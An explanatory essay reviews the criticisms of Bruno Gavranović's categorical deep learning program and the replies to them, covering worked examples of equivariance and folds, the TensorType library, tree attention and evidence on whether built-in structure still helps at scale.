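# Criticisms of Bruno Gavranović's categorical deep learning program and the responses to them

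## What categorical deep learning claims

Categorical deep learning is a research program that uses category theory, the mathematics of objects, the maps between them and how those maps compose, to specify the architectures of neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. People choose the architecture before training. It determines which numbers feed into which, in what order, and where the same weight is reused. Engineers have found most good architectures by trial and error, and supporters of the program hope to derive them from a theory instead.

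The best-known advocate of categorical deep learning is Bruno Gavranović, who received his doctorate from the University of Strathclyde in March 2024. His thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), compares deep learning to alchemy because researchers have recipes that work but "no periodic table of neural network architectures". It covers the whole training process, including backpropagation, which works out how each weight should change.

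The program's name comes from a shorter paper that concentrates on architecture, *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*. Gavranović wrote it for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning with Paul Lessard, his colleague at the start-up Symbolica, and Andrew Dudzik, Tamara von Glehn, João Araújo and Petar Veličković of Google DeepMind. It is a position paper, a format for arguing a view, and it starts from a complaint about how people describe networks.

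### Constraints and code

Gavranović and colleagues hold that no existing theory handles both the constraints on a neural network and its implementation well, and that category theory can. A constraint might require that shifting the input image shift the output by the same amount. The implementation is the sequence of arithmetic steps, usually written as code in a library such as PyTorch or JAX. Stating a constraint doesn't provide a program that satisfies it, and it is hard to work out from code which constraints a program obeys.

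The most successful theory on the constraint side is geometric deep learning, which Bronstein, Bruna, Cohen and Veličković set out in 2021. Its users begin with the symmetries of their data and solve for layers that are equivariant to them, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. Equivariance to shifts of an image leads to the convolutional layers used in image recognition, and equivariance to reorderings of a graph's nodes leads to graph neural networks.

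Symmetries can always be undone, so they offer little help in designing networks to imitate the many computations that can't be. In *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode with several of the paper's authors, one of them gives the example of finding shortest paths. Many different road maps have the same shortest distances, so nobody can recover the map from the distances. Gavranović and colleagues also object that solving the equivariance constraints is hard in unfamiliar settings, and that the method typically treats one linear layer at a time, without accounting for the nonlinear functions between layers.

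### Two pixels

Their treatment of symmetry is easiest to see on the smallest possible image, two pixels with brightnesses x₁ and x₂. Suppose a linear layer turns this image into another two-pixel image. Four weights describe the layer completely:

(x₁, x₂) ↦ (a·x₁ + b·x₂, c·x₁ + d·x₂)

Now require that it make no difference whether one swaps the pixels before applying the layer or after. Swapping before gives (b·x₁ + a·x₂, d·x₁ + c·x₂). Swapping after gives (c·x₁ + d·x₂, a·x₁ + b·x₂). These agree for every image only if b = c and a = d, so the layer's matrix must be

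[[a, b], [b, a]]

and four weights have become two. With a = 2 and b = 1, the image (3, 5) goes to (11, 13) and the swapped image (5, 3) goes to (13, 11), as required.

The constraint forces the weights to be shared, so there are fewer numbers to learn, and what is learned about one pixel also applies to the other. On a longer ring of pixels, the same reasoning gives convolutional layers, in which each row of the matrix is the row above shifted by one place.

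A category consists of objects and maps between them, with an identity map for each object and an associative rule for composing maps whose ends match. For example, vector spaces and matrices form a category, where matrices compose by multiplication when their dimensions match. An algebra here is an object together with an operation on it, such as the two-pixel images with the swap. An algebra homomorphism is a map between two algebras that preserves the operation, so applying the operation and then the map gives the same result as applying the map and then the operation, as was required of the two-pixel layer. An equivariant map is an algebra homomorphism for which the operations are symmetries.

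So far this is new vocabulary for an old idea. Gavranović (2024) called it "in many ways, a trivial step" in the slides for his April talk, *Categorical Deep Learning*. The step matters only if it allows operations that are not symmetries.

### A list of numbers

Functional programmers build lists from Nil, the empty list, and Cons(h, t), which puts an element h in front of a list t. For example, [2, 5, 3] is Cons(2, Cons(5, Cons(3, Nil))). Putting an element in front is not a symmetry, because it makes the list longer and adding more elements can't restore the original.

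Gavranović and colleagues bundle the two ingredients into a single operation by means of a functor, a rule that takes objects to objects and maps to maps while respecting composition. The functor for lists takes a set X to 1 + A × X, which one can read as "either nothing, or an element of A together with an element of X". An algebra for this functor is then a set with a starting value r₀ and a rule r₁ for combining a new element with a value already in hand. Lists are one such algebra, with Nil as the starting value and Cons as the rule. Ordinary numbers are another, with r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = h + s. A homomorphism f from lists to numbers has to satisfy two equations:

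f(Nil) = r₀

f(Cons(h, t)) = r₁(h, f(t))

For [2, 5, 3], they give 2 + f([5, 3]), then 2 + (5 + f([3])), then 2 + (5 + (3 + 0)), which is 10. Programmers call such a function a fold. It is a case of structural recursion, which computes a result for a list or tree by combining the results for its parts. Replacing addition with "take the larger" would give 5, and neither result is enough to reconstruct the list. The same recipe produced the two-pixel layer, but this example involves no symmetry.

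There is a difference between the examples, though. The swap left two weights free for training to set. A fold leaves nothing free: once r₀ and r₁ are in place, exactly one homomorphism exists, and it fixes the answer for lists of every length. Any learning has to happen inside r₀ and r₁ themselves. Suppose, then, that r₀ is a trainable number and that

r₁(h, s) = tanh(u·h + v·s + w)

where u, v and w are weights and tanh is a standard function that squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1. On [2, 5, 3] the fold works from the far end of the list:

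s₁ = tanh(3u + v·r₀ + w)

s₂ = tanh(5u + v·s₁ + w)

s₃ = tanh(2u + v·s₂ + w)

This is a small recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time while carrying a running state. Gavranović and colleagues change the functor to get recursive networks, which work on trees, and reverse the arrows to get networks that take inputs and emit outputs indefinitely.

### Para and weight tying

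The tanh formula contains a nonlinear function and an explicit set of weights, neither of which the linear setting of the pixel example can represent. To handle them, the paper uses Para, a construction from earlier work. A map from A to B in Para is a pair (P, f), where P is a set of possible parameters and f: P × A → B is a function that takes a parameter and an input. Chaining (P, f) with a second map (Q, g) produces a map whose parameters come from Q × P, because the composite needs both sets of weights.

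By default, this bookkeeping keeps all weights separate. Chaining three copies of the recurrent cell gives three independent versions of u, v and w, which training could change in different ways. Engineers prevent this by weight tying, which means using the same learned parameters in several places. Para can express weight tying because it also contains maps between maps, which makes it a 2-category. These maps are called reparameterisations. Each is a function from a new parameter set P′ to the old set P, and its output supplies the old network's weights. If a network uses parameters from P × P, the copy map p ↦ (p, p) ties them, so a single p serves in both places. Similarly, the map (a, b) ↦ (a, b, b, a) fills the two-pixel layer's four slots from two weights. In the Machine Learning Street Talk episode, one of the authors stresses that copying is only the simplest case, and that a reparameterisation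 can encode other relationships between weights.

Gavranović and colleagues justify weight tying in the recurrent network by checking directly that the copy map makes the homomorphism equations hold, so the tied network respects the structure of lists. They also prove a more general result about "lax" algebras in Para, whose laws hold only up to a reparameterisation. The parameters of such an algebra automatically have copying and discarding operations that obey the expected laws, so weight tying follows from the definition. They leave as a conjecture, in the appendix, a general statement that would cover the step from a single cell's algebra to the algebra of the whole unrolled network.

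### Four claims of rising strength

Supporters of the program claim several things for this machinery, and the claims need very different kinds of evidence.

The most modest claim is that one can rederive known architectures in the framework. The paper does this for graph networks, networks for data on spheres, convolutional networks for general symmetry groups, and recurrent and recursive networks. The title's "All Architectures" goes further than these examples. The word "All" was missing from the title of the first preprint, and the paper contains no worked derivation of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Gavranović and colleagues do say that geometric deep learning already explains self-attention, the transformer's central component, and the thesis has a section on transformers.

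A bolder claim is that the theory supplies criteria for correct weight tying. The paper offers a theorem, several worked cases and the unproved conjecture, and it introduces the general claim with the words "we hypothesise that more is true". Tying is correct only relative to a structure that somebody has already chosen. If the data are really trees and an engineer treats them as lists, the wrong network will satisfy the criteria.

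The same hypothesis includes the claim that the theory can guide the design of new architectures. The paper offers no experimental support for this claim, and neither its main text nor its twenty pages of appendices report a trained model or a benchmark score. In the thesis, Gavranović calls his framework prescriptive and not merely descriptive, by which he means that programmers could implement it directly in a sufficiently expressive language. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the theory can be used to work out which network to build. He acknowledges that categorical deep learning "hasn't quite justified itself with many new insights". When he announced both works to other category theorists in March 2024, he said that he and his colleagues were "still trying to figure out many parts of this". Software came later, and he has continued to work on the problem. In April 2026, posting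 as bgavran (2026), he announced an essay on building type systems into the training of networks.

The most ambitious claim is that this approach leads to verifiable AI. Gavranović and colleagues hope eventually to specify the kinds of argument a network may use to reach its conclusions, and they suggest networks that learn only well-typed programs or verifiably correct logic. The two-pixel layer gives some support to this hope, because its guarantee holds for any a and b, so training cannot break it. But a guarantee of this kind doesn't ensure correct answers. A fold always applies one rule to each element in turn, and if training has produced a bad rule, the network will add up the list wrongly every time. To guarantee good reasoning, someone would have to express it as an algebra, and the paper contains no example of that.

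Sympathetic outsiders have treated this as work still to do. A few weeks after the preprint, CyberCat Institute researchers who apply category theory to agents and games wrote a post called *Learning with Invariant Preferences*. It proposed architectures that would provably act on preferences their designers had chosen. The post was a pitch for an unfunded project, and it warned that such a system could be only as safe as its internal model of the world is accurate.

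Critics object that the theory has brought little practical gain because it mostly redescribes networks that engineers already had. They also say its mathematics, whose learning curve Gavranović himself calls steep, is too difficult for most people who build networks. Their scaling objection is that general methods with more data and computing power will outperform any structure people design by hand.

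## Whether the theory offers more than a new description

The redescription objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can build the known neural networks without category theory, and they did.
2. Restating one of those networks in category theory doesn't make it more accurate or cheaper to run.
3. Category theory takes a long time to learn.
4. So it is worth learning for this purpose only if it leads to new designs, theorems or experimental results.

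Nobody disputes that engineers were tying the weights of recurrent networks decades before anyone used lax algebras to justify the practice. A new description doesn't change the network, but it might help the people who work on it notice an error or carry an idea from one kind of data to another. Much of the dispute is about whether this has happened.

### Doubts from category theorists

Some of the clearest versions of the objection come from people who like category theory. The mathematician John Baez (2021) asked in *around machine learning*, a thread on a chat server for category theorists, whether anyone had done something practical with the categorical account of learning. Jules Hedges, whom Gavranović's thesis thanks as a second, informal supervisor, replied that he knew of nothing and that it was "still not clear what the real benefit of this stuff is". Baez described the applications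 he knew of as research in progress that wouldn't persuade sceptics. Categorical deep learning (CDL) did not yet have a name, but they were discussing work that Gavranović had contributed to and that CDL later built on.

People keep asking whether category theory gives machine learning more than a new description. In June 2025, a reader commenting on Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), a blog post about recruitment at Symbolica, asked which concrete machine learning problems categories were solving. Baez answered that he thought category theory was better at solving abstract ones. That October, in *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, a master's student, Pierre R (2025), relayed a more specific question from a professor who works in category theory, who wanted to know whether AI researchers use the subject mainly as a concise language, or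 whether some results would be impossible or much harder to obtain without its theorems.

Nobody who replied to the student named a paper. One respondent, James Deikun, thought there probably weren't any important results of this kind, but he blamed the state of AI theory in general. He argued that hardly any theorems apply to the systems people use, so the lack of categorical ones is little evidence of what category theory could do. That seems fair, but the same argument could defend any other theory equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer this one.

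When adnamemecek posted *Building ML framework with Rust and Category Theory* to the forum Hacker News in 2026, a commenter with a mathematics degree wrote of machine learning frameworks that "you really don't need category theory to describe them". The commenter conceded that they might not grasp what category theory offers. Another user defended category theory as a way to connect branches of mathematics and said it often isn't intended to add anything.

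These people were all expressing doubts about a wider field, not criticising the 2024 position paper. The blog question comes closest, because it appeared under a post about Symbolica, but it too was about categories in general. The objection also applies to CDL, since the position paper reports no experiments, but nobody in these exchanges had tested CDL and found that it fell short.

### The replies

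Gavranović answers that his framework is prescriptive, by which he means that programmers can implement it directly. His thesis announcement, *My PhD Thesis is out!* (bgavran, 2024), contrasts this with theories that only describe some properties of supervised learning. This would be an advantage, but it doesn't answer the second premise, because engineers already have code for the networks in question.

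Hedges offered a more modest defence in 2021, which he called the old "common language" line. He argued that machine learning produces far more papers than anyone can read, and that a shared vocabulary might help people see which of them contain the same idea. He added that category theorists are biased judges of whether their vocabulary makes things easier to understand. Gavranović and colleagues make a similar case in the position paper, where they describe category theory as a system of interfaces that people learn once and then apply across the sciences. This argument is weaker for engineers who work only on neural networks, because they would put in the same effort to learn the theory as somebody who also works on probability and programming languages, but would use it in only one field.

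A third defence is that category theory reliably produces good definitions. One speaker in the Machine Learning Street Talk episode gives the example of treating a symmetry group as a category. The standard definition of a map between functors then gives the definition of an equivariant map, with no cleverness required. But the speaker also says that specialists have very often found these definitions independently. This is good evidence that the method can be trusted, but it also fits the critics' complaint that the theory redescribes what is already known. A definition that came from the theory first, and that engineers later found they needed, would be more persuasive.

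The theory led Gavranović to something new in at least one early case. In his master's thesis, *Compositional Deep Learning* (2019), he used a categorical framework to come up with a way of training networks and a new task, deleting objects from images and inserting them. However, this example concerns training more than architecture, and someone without the theory might have had the same idea.

Baez answered the student in the 2025 thread differently, saying he finds that applied category theory is often more useful for the software built around it than for its theorems. This claim is easier to check, because Gavranović has written such software.

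### Tensors shaped like trees

*TensorType* is a library that Gavranović publishes on GitHub as bgavran. A tensor here is an array of numbers, such as a list, a table or a stack of tables, and nearly all deep learning software works by manipulating tensors. Unlike in PyTorch or JAX, the compiler checks the shapes of tensors before the program runs, and the tensors needn't be rectangular.

The shape checks rely on dependent types, which are types that can depend on a value, such as "list of length n". Gavranović wrote the library in Idris 2, a programming language that has them. A program that declares a table with three rows of four numbers won't compile if it puts five numbers in the first row or adds the table to a list of six numbers. In PyTorch, the second error typically appears only when the program reaches the faulty line, which may be some way into an expensive run.

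Trees make a better test, because ordinary tensor libraries have no tree type. In a tree with 60 at the top, 7 and 2 beneath it, and −42 and 46 beneath the 7, an index is a path. The path "right" leads to the 2. Gavranović represents data with containers, a construction from type theory that specifies the possible shapes of a piece of data and, for each shape, the positions where values can go. This tree has five positions, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to follow a path to a position that doesn't exist, such as "right, then right".

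Containers also compose, and this is where the category theory is useful. Gavranović defines every tensor in the library with a single line of code that folds a list of containers together. The line turns "three places" and "four places" into the usual three-by-four table, and "binary tree" and "three places" into a tree with three numbers at each position. The programmer doesn't have to write a separate library for each combination.

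The motivation given in Gavranović's *TensorType* (2026), an abstract for that year's Applied Category Theory conference, is that AI systems increasingly work on proofs, algebraic expressions and other branching data. Researchers currently flatten these into sequences, which he says loses information that should guide learning. He also concedes a good deal to the critics, writing that earlier attempts at deep learning frameworks in languages with compile-time types have struggled, "typically only replicating what exists".

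Part of TensorType also replicates existing tools. He reports that it can reshape a tensor in constant time, meaning that turning a list of a million numbers into a table takes no longer than turning a list of six. NumPy and PyTorch already do this with a bookkeeping mechanism called strides. In TensorType, he says, the optimisation follows from the design and needs no separate mechanism. The result is elegant, but users wouldn't notice any difference in speed. Shape checking is also reaching mainstream tools by another route. Pyrefly's talk at a 2026 Python summit presented an experimental feature that adds tensor shapes to Python's type system. Hedges foresaw this difficulty in 2021, remarking that in language design category theorists would be competing with people who use only experience and common sense.

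The tree-shaped tensors are harder to dismiss as just a new description, because they let a programmer write and check things that the standard libraries don't support. Whether they lead to better models is unknown. Neither the library's README nor the 2026 abstract reports a trained model, speed measurements or a comparison with a standard baseline. The README describes the library as "not yet performant" and lists automatic differentiation, which training depends on, as a planned feature.

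### Attention over trees and functions

To demonstrate what TensorType can express, Gavranović offers an architecture that generalises the attention used in transformers. In ordinary attention, each position in a sequence has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The network takes the dot product of one position's query with every position's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values.

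The generalisation comes from a post by the CyberCat Institute (2025). The procedure for lists only requires a way to pair up the entries of two structures, apply a function to every entry, and add entries together, so any structure that supports these operations can have its own version of attention.

For example, the trees ((1, 2), 3) and (5, 4) have numbers only at their tips. The 5 sits opposite the whole branch (1, 2), so it is copied to both tips of that branch. This pairs 1 with 5, 2 with 5, and 3 with 4, and the dot product is 5 + 10 + 12 = 27. For two lists of equal length, the same method gives the usual dot product.

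It is less clear what this adds to a transformer. If the data form a tree, each tip holds an ordinary list of features, and the averaging weights run over all the tips, then each tip's output is a weighted average of the values at every tip, with weights that come from dot products between features. The branching doesn't affect the arithmetic, so flattening the tree into a sequence, applying ordinary attention and rebuilding the tree would give identical numbers. A designer who wants the tree to matter has to use it somewhere else, perhaps by restricting which tips can attend to which, or by making the features themselves into trees. The general definition permits such choices but includes no guidance on which to make. As its author points out, the model also can't discover a tree in unstructured data, because the input must already contain the structure.

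The post does contain a trained model, though it isn't one of Gavranović's and doesn't use trees. Its author replaced lists with functions of a continuous variable, so that sums became integrals, and called the result Funcformer. Each function was represented as a sum of standard polynomials to make the model computable. The model learned to solve Poisson's equation, a textbook equation of physics, for randomly generated smooth inputs. The post says it "appears to converge well", but shows only one example solution and a video, and gives no error figure or comparison with another method. Funcformer also turned out to be very similar to the Fourier neural operator, an already published model. The author took this similarity as a sanity check on the approach, which is reasonable, but it also means that the only design anyone has trained is close to an existing one.

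The tree version fared worse, as the post's author had tried to implement it and found it very hard to run efficiently, especially on the graphics processors that train modern networks. Those chips are fast because they multiply rectangular matrices, which the construction replaces with something more general. The author concludes that, until someone writes specialised low-level code, it isn't obvious that these models do better than the normal transformer.

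### Making the function itself the parameter

In February 2026, Hedges described joint work with Gavranović in *Autodiff through function types*, written for the CyberCat Institute. He warned at the start that the idea sounds as though it should revolutionise machine learning, "but then doesn't". His explanation is an instructive account of the program's limits by someone working within it.

Backpropagation computes how a small change to each value in a program would change the final error. When the value is a number, the result is another number. But programs can also pass functions as values, and it isn't obvious what the result should be for a function. Hedges and Gavranović derive one from general categorical principles. It is a list of pairs. Each pair contains an input the program gave the function and the gradient of the error with respect to the function's output for that input. Hedges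 says the method isn't new, though this derivation of it might be.

If a program can backpropagate to a function, training might adjust the function itself. The architecture would then consist of one instruction, "apply the function to the input", and it would suit every problem, so nobody would need to design architectures again.

Backpropagation only supplies gradients, and another procedure has to use them. Suppose the function starts as 0 everywhere, and the training data require an output of 1 for the input 2 and an output of 4 for the input 5. The gradients affect only those two inputs, so after enough steps of gradient descent, the function returns the target outputs for 2 and 5 but still returns 0 for 3. A straight line through the two training points would give 2 for that input, but nothing in the procedure makes the function follow a line or any other pattern, so the function only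 memorises the data.

One can fix this by representing the function with a neural network and training it on the list of pairs. But then somebody has to choose the network's architecture, and the result, in Hedges's words, is "ordinary deep learning with extra steps". The universal scheme lacked an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a model favour some patterns over others before it sees any data.

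CDL calls for carefully chosen structure, so this failure doesn't refute it. If anything, the failure shows why architecture matters. But it does count against the hope that a natural enough construction will be useful because it is natural. The categorical derivation was sound and involved essentially no arbitrary choices, but the choices it avoided were the ones that make learning work. Hedges still thinks the technique could have practical uses, such as letting programmers write architectures with the ordinary tools of functional programming. He expects that making it fast would require new low-level software.

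### Who has to learn it

The accessibility objection would stand even if the theory worked, because a framework that produced better networks would still have little influence if the people who build networks couldn't use it. In the 2021 thread, a practitioner who was building a categorical machine learning framework told Baez that peers met such ideas "with derision if not downright hostility". The objection also weakens the common-language defence, since researchers who don't know the language can't benefit from it.

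Readers of the position paper need to understand functors, monads and their algebras, then 2-categories and the lax versions of the same notions. Few engineers learn any of this in their training. Gavranović observes in his thesis that category theorists move easily between fields because they already share this background, but that doesn't reduce how much everyone else has to learn.

Software might spare people the theory, much as PyTorch spares them from working out derivatives by hand. This is one aim of TensorType, which is meant to offer the familiar NumPy and PyTorch interface. Someone who only wants to multiply two tables can do so without knowing what a container is, but building something new still requires the theory. In the library's source file for attention, *NN.Architectures.Transformer.Attention*, the computation takes four lines and its type signature takes fourteen. Most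 of the signature consists of conditions on the data, such as having a way to pair entries and a way to combine them. A researcher who invents a new structure must supply these in a language that few machine learning engineers know. The types have moved the work from people who use architectures to people who design them, and designers are the audience Gavranović most wants to reach.

He rejects this way of counting. Replying on Hacker News in July 2025 to a talk that he thought had misunderstood the subject, bgavran wrote, "Dependent types do not add complexity to our system, they reveal it," and gave his tensor library as the example. He is largely right about shapes. Two matrices must have compatible shapes to be multiplied in any language, and a PyTorch programmer who doesn't declare the shapes has to remember them or write them in comments.

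But dependent types create extra work. An Idris programmer may have to prove that n + m equals m + n before the compiler will accept a list of length n + m where one of length m + n is expected. Types also miss some mistakes. In TensorType's self-attention, the query, key and value matrices all have the same type, so a program that mixes up two of them will still compile.

In a 2025 Mastodon post, Gavranović, writing as bgavran, said he was surprised by how pleasant it had been to implement transformers in Idris. He had by then spent years on the underlying theory, so his experience is a poor guide to anyone else's. *Tree Transformers*, an essay by a programmer who writes as astledsa, describes rebuilding self-attention for trees in plain Python, starting from the CyberCat Institute's post on generalised transformers and using three functions, which pair, map and combine. The essay reports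 no training results, but astledsa understood the design well enough to implement it without first learning the category theory.

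## Whether larger models make built-in structure unnecessary

The scaling objection goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers keep overrating their own insight. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, they built in what people knew about the problem, which helped until computing power got cheaper and general methods, chiefly search and learning, overtook the hand-built systems.

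This history counts against CDL only if an architecture derived from an algebra is human knowledge of the kind Sutton had in mind, and if data and computing power keep growing. Any advantage CDL's networks have would then be temporary.

When people discussed Symbolica online in 2024, one sceptic cited Sutton's bitter lesson as a reason to bet against the company having much commercial success. Another participant replied that Sutton recommended learning and search, so his criticism doesn't apply to a system that learns, as long as it can use more computing power. This seems right, and Sutton listed convolution among the few built-in ideas that modern vision networks keep. But the condition about computing power is demanding. Attention over trees, for example, has so far run badly on the graphics processors that make scaling possible.

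The sceptic also said that structured methods might be useful for writing code and proving theorems, but have a poor record on messy problems such as classification, where adding more layers works well. Some of these problems involve data, such as photographs of cats, that nobody has described algebraically.

Gavranović replied to this kind of doubt in April 2024, in a comment under Baez's post about jobs at Symbolica. He said the question is how many examples an architecture needs to learn a task. He wrote that transformers learn the appropriate equivariance from data but fail at structural recursion, and he cited three papers.

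### The papers behind his reply

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, examined 410 image classifiers. A classifier's answer shouldn't change when a picture shifts slightly, so they calculated how fast each network's output changes as the picture starts to shift. Among networks of similar accuracy, they found no significant difference in this rate between convolutional networks, which are designed for this symmetry, and vision transformers, which aren't. Convolutional networks lose part of their built-in symmetry when an image moves by a fraction of a pixel, because their nonlinear functions and downsampling layers distort fine detail.

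Larger models, more data and better training reduced the error more than an architectural fix did. On rotated handwritten digits, a pretrained transformer misclassified 1.14% after further training, which beat four of six networks with rotation built in, though the best of the six misclassified only 0.68%. These results support the first half of Gavranović's reply, but that half helps his critics, because it shows that a model can learn through training what would otherwise be built into its architecture. Gruver and colleagues still recommend built-in constraints where a symmetry must hold exactly, as it does for molecules.

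In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, with two encoder and two decoder layers, to add 1 to a binary number. The recursive method starts at the right and turns each 1 into a 0 until it reaches a 0, which it turns into a 1. For example, 1011 becomes 1100. Given the digits in their usual order, the network learned a shortcut instead. It found where the carrying would stop, copied everything before that point, and wrote a 1 followed by 0s.

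The shortcut fails on numbers like 111, which have no 0 to absorb the carry and so need an extra digit. The network got every such number wrong at the greatest depths tested, and in 91% of its failures the answer had one 0 too few, as if 111 became 100 instead of 1000.

A second task was to list the letters in a tree. For a tree with *a* at the top, *c* on the left and *t* on the right, one standard order is *a, c, t*, which is also the order of the letters in the input. The network could produce this order for unfamiliar trees by copying the letters and skipping the brackets. Another standard order, *c, a, t*, requires keeping track of branches, and the network failed completely at it. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), a follow-up, points out that transformers have no recursion in their architecture, because they don't call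 themselves. But Zhang and colleagues describe their networks as toy models and leave large language models for later work.

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained a larger model, a LLaMA network with 150 million parameters, from scratch. In one of their four tasks, the last two characters of each word point to the next word, and the model has to follow these pointers while writing down the neighbour of every word it visits. The network learned the component skills separately, but it needed about a million examples to combine them, roughly ten times as many as for all the components together. Training on the components brought no significant benefit. A simple search program with 121 settings learned the task from a single example, though the researchers gave it the components as ready-made operations.

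This is the best evidence of the three for building in structure, but things other than architecture also helped. A transformer with 28 million parameters learned the task from 300,000 examples once the researchers also trained it to predict intermediate steps. The larger network had scored 0% with that much data. Thomm and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro descriptions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step, and both still scored 0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out months after Gavranović cited the paper, reached 70% with a description and step-by-step reasoning.

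So Gavranović had reasonable evidence that transformers at the time learned recursion badly. But none of the three papers tests his solution, since none compares a transformer with a network designed using CDL.

### Does universal approximation help the critics?

A big enough neural network can approximate any function, including recursive ones, and a defender of scaling might cite this universal approximation theorem. In a discussion of his thesis, Gavranović compared such approximation to fitting many small squares under a curve. He explained that a finite dataset always leaves some part of the input unseen, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a sensible answer there. He thinks transformers do something similar when they learn algorithms, and that they might manage 10 or perhaps 20 steps of a recursion but eventually break down.

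Gavranović is right that the theorem guarantees only that good weights exist, not that training will find them. A network therefore needs some inductive bias to generalise. It doesn't follow that the bias should come from category theory, because training data, training objectives and ordinary engineering can also supply one.

Categorical structure isn't enough either. The small recurrent network with the tanh rule is a fold, but its state stays between −1 and 1, so it can never equal 10, the sum of [2, 5, 3]. If the output were multiplied by a constant, the network would still fail on longer lists. The designer must also choose a suitable state and family of rules, and the fold equations don't determine either.

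This gap came up in the same discussion when someone asked about an AI that plays the racing game Trackmania. Gavranović said the AI seemed to need assumptions drawn from physics, but he wasn't sure what algebraic structure could encode them.

### Symmetry at scale

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether built-in symmetry still helps as models and datasets grow. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with built-in symmetry (equivariant networks) and without it (plain networks) to predict how rigid bodies interact. The plain networks could match the equivariant ones in data efficiency if they trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples (data augmentation). But the equivariant networks did better at every computing budget tested. If Sutton's lesson applied straightforwardly to symmetry, one would expect the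 plain networks to catch up within that range.

Chemists have had the same argument over interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Rotating a molecule shouldn't change its energy, and the forces should rotate with it. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) disputes the growing preference for plain networks, which don't have these rules built in, and concludes that equivariance matters even more at scale. But *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that plain networks trained on large, diverse datasets can match the accuracy of leading equivariant ones. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) adds that plain networks scale better because their operations suit current hardware.

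These results can all be true. An equivariant network may be more accurate than a plain one for the same amount of compute in one comparison, while in another the plain network catches up because it is easier to train on a huge dataset. A practitioner who cares only about average accuracy has no general reason to prefer either.

Models without built-in symmetry may still fail to respect it exactly. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored many such models on how well they respect rotations. Those with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000, while the plain ones scored near 0.000. The score doesn't measure accuracy, and the paper recommends training on rotated copies as an easy remedy. Its results for mirror reflections give less support to the view that scale is enough. Some models that don't enforce this symmetry learned it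 to machine precision, but others built the same way failed, and the size of the training set didn't explain the difference.

*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a compromise called TransIP, which adds a term to the training objective that pushes a standard transformer towards equivariance. If this works well enough, people could use a theory to specify the property they want without changing the architecture. CDL's mathematics would still have some value in that case, but its program of deriving architectures would have less.

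All of these experiments concern symmetries, which geometric deep learning already handled. CDL's distinctive claim is about operations that can't be undone. A scaling comparison between transformers and networks built around folds would test that claim far more directly.

### Adding and multiplying

In the December 2025 episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, Gavranović's co-author Andrew Dudzik says that language models can't really add. He says ChatGPT gets sums like 888 + 112 right because it recognises a pattern that gives a 1 followed by 0s. If one digit changes, to make 878 + 112, the carry stops at the 7 and the answer is 990. When a long sum is changed in this way, he says, the model produces nonsense or still gives the answer to the original sum. This is an anecdote, and he gives no error rate or model version. Another speaker in the episode thinks a language model can learn the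 procedure for addition, apart from occasional slips of the kind people make.

Exact addition is a good example of what CDL is meant to achieve. A program can add two numbers column by column from the right, taking two digits and a carry at each step and returning one digit and a new carry. This is structural recursion, and the same rule works for numbers of any length.

Building carrying into a network that learns by gradient descent is harder. Dudzik imagines a wheel numbered 0 to 9 that has to turn a second wheel when it passes 9. If the first wheel goes from 9 to 0, it may have moved forward by 1, forward by 11 or back by 9. Each requires a different movement of the second wheel, so knowing the first wheel's old and new positions isn't enough. He says the mechanism is easy in discrete mathematics but subtle in the continuous mathematics that gradient descent needs, where the simplest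 example involves a sphere in four-dimensional space. He presents this as a research problem and describes no trained network that solves it.

Petar Veličković says that frontier models perform hundreds of billions of multiplications to produce a single token, yet can't reliably multiply even relatively small numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, which is 4 steps for two digits and 2,500 for fifty. A network limited to a fixed amount of computation won't have enough for sufficiently long numbers. Letting it reason in writing gives it more steps, but Veličković regards such measures as patches that help with some problems and fail on others. He wants a system that can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, or decline to answer. He doesn't expect perfection, since he says he would make mistakes with fifty-digit numbers himself.

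One alternative to built-in structure is to give the model a calculator. Veličković argues that even the best tool is useless to a model that can't predict the right inputs for it, and Dudzik argues that constant tool calls are inefficient in a long chain of reasoning. These are reasons to want better networks, but they don't show that tools will fail. Veličković himself says that most of the scientific advances he knows of from language models came from combining them with a conventional algorithm. His examples include AlphaGeometry, which paired a language model with a prover for geometry problems.

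### Proofs with an outside checker

Theorem proving and code have exact rules, so they ought to suit CDL better than photographs do, and Symbolica named both as commercial targets. But on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reported on both proofs, which came with versions for the proof checker Lean.

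Lean is a programming language with dependent types. A theorem in Lean is a type, a proof is a program of that type, and the checker accepts the proof only if the types match. The guarantee comes entirely from the checker, whether a mathematician, a transformer or a categorical network wrote the program. A model can therefore make any number of mistakes before it finds a proof that passes.

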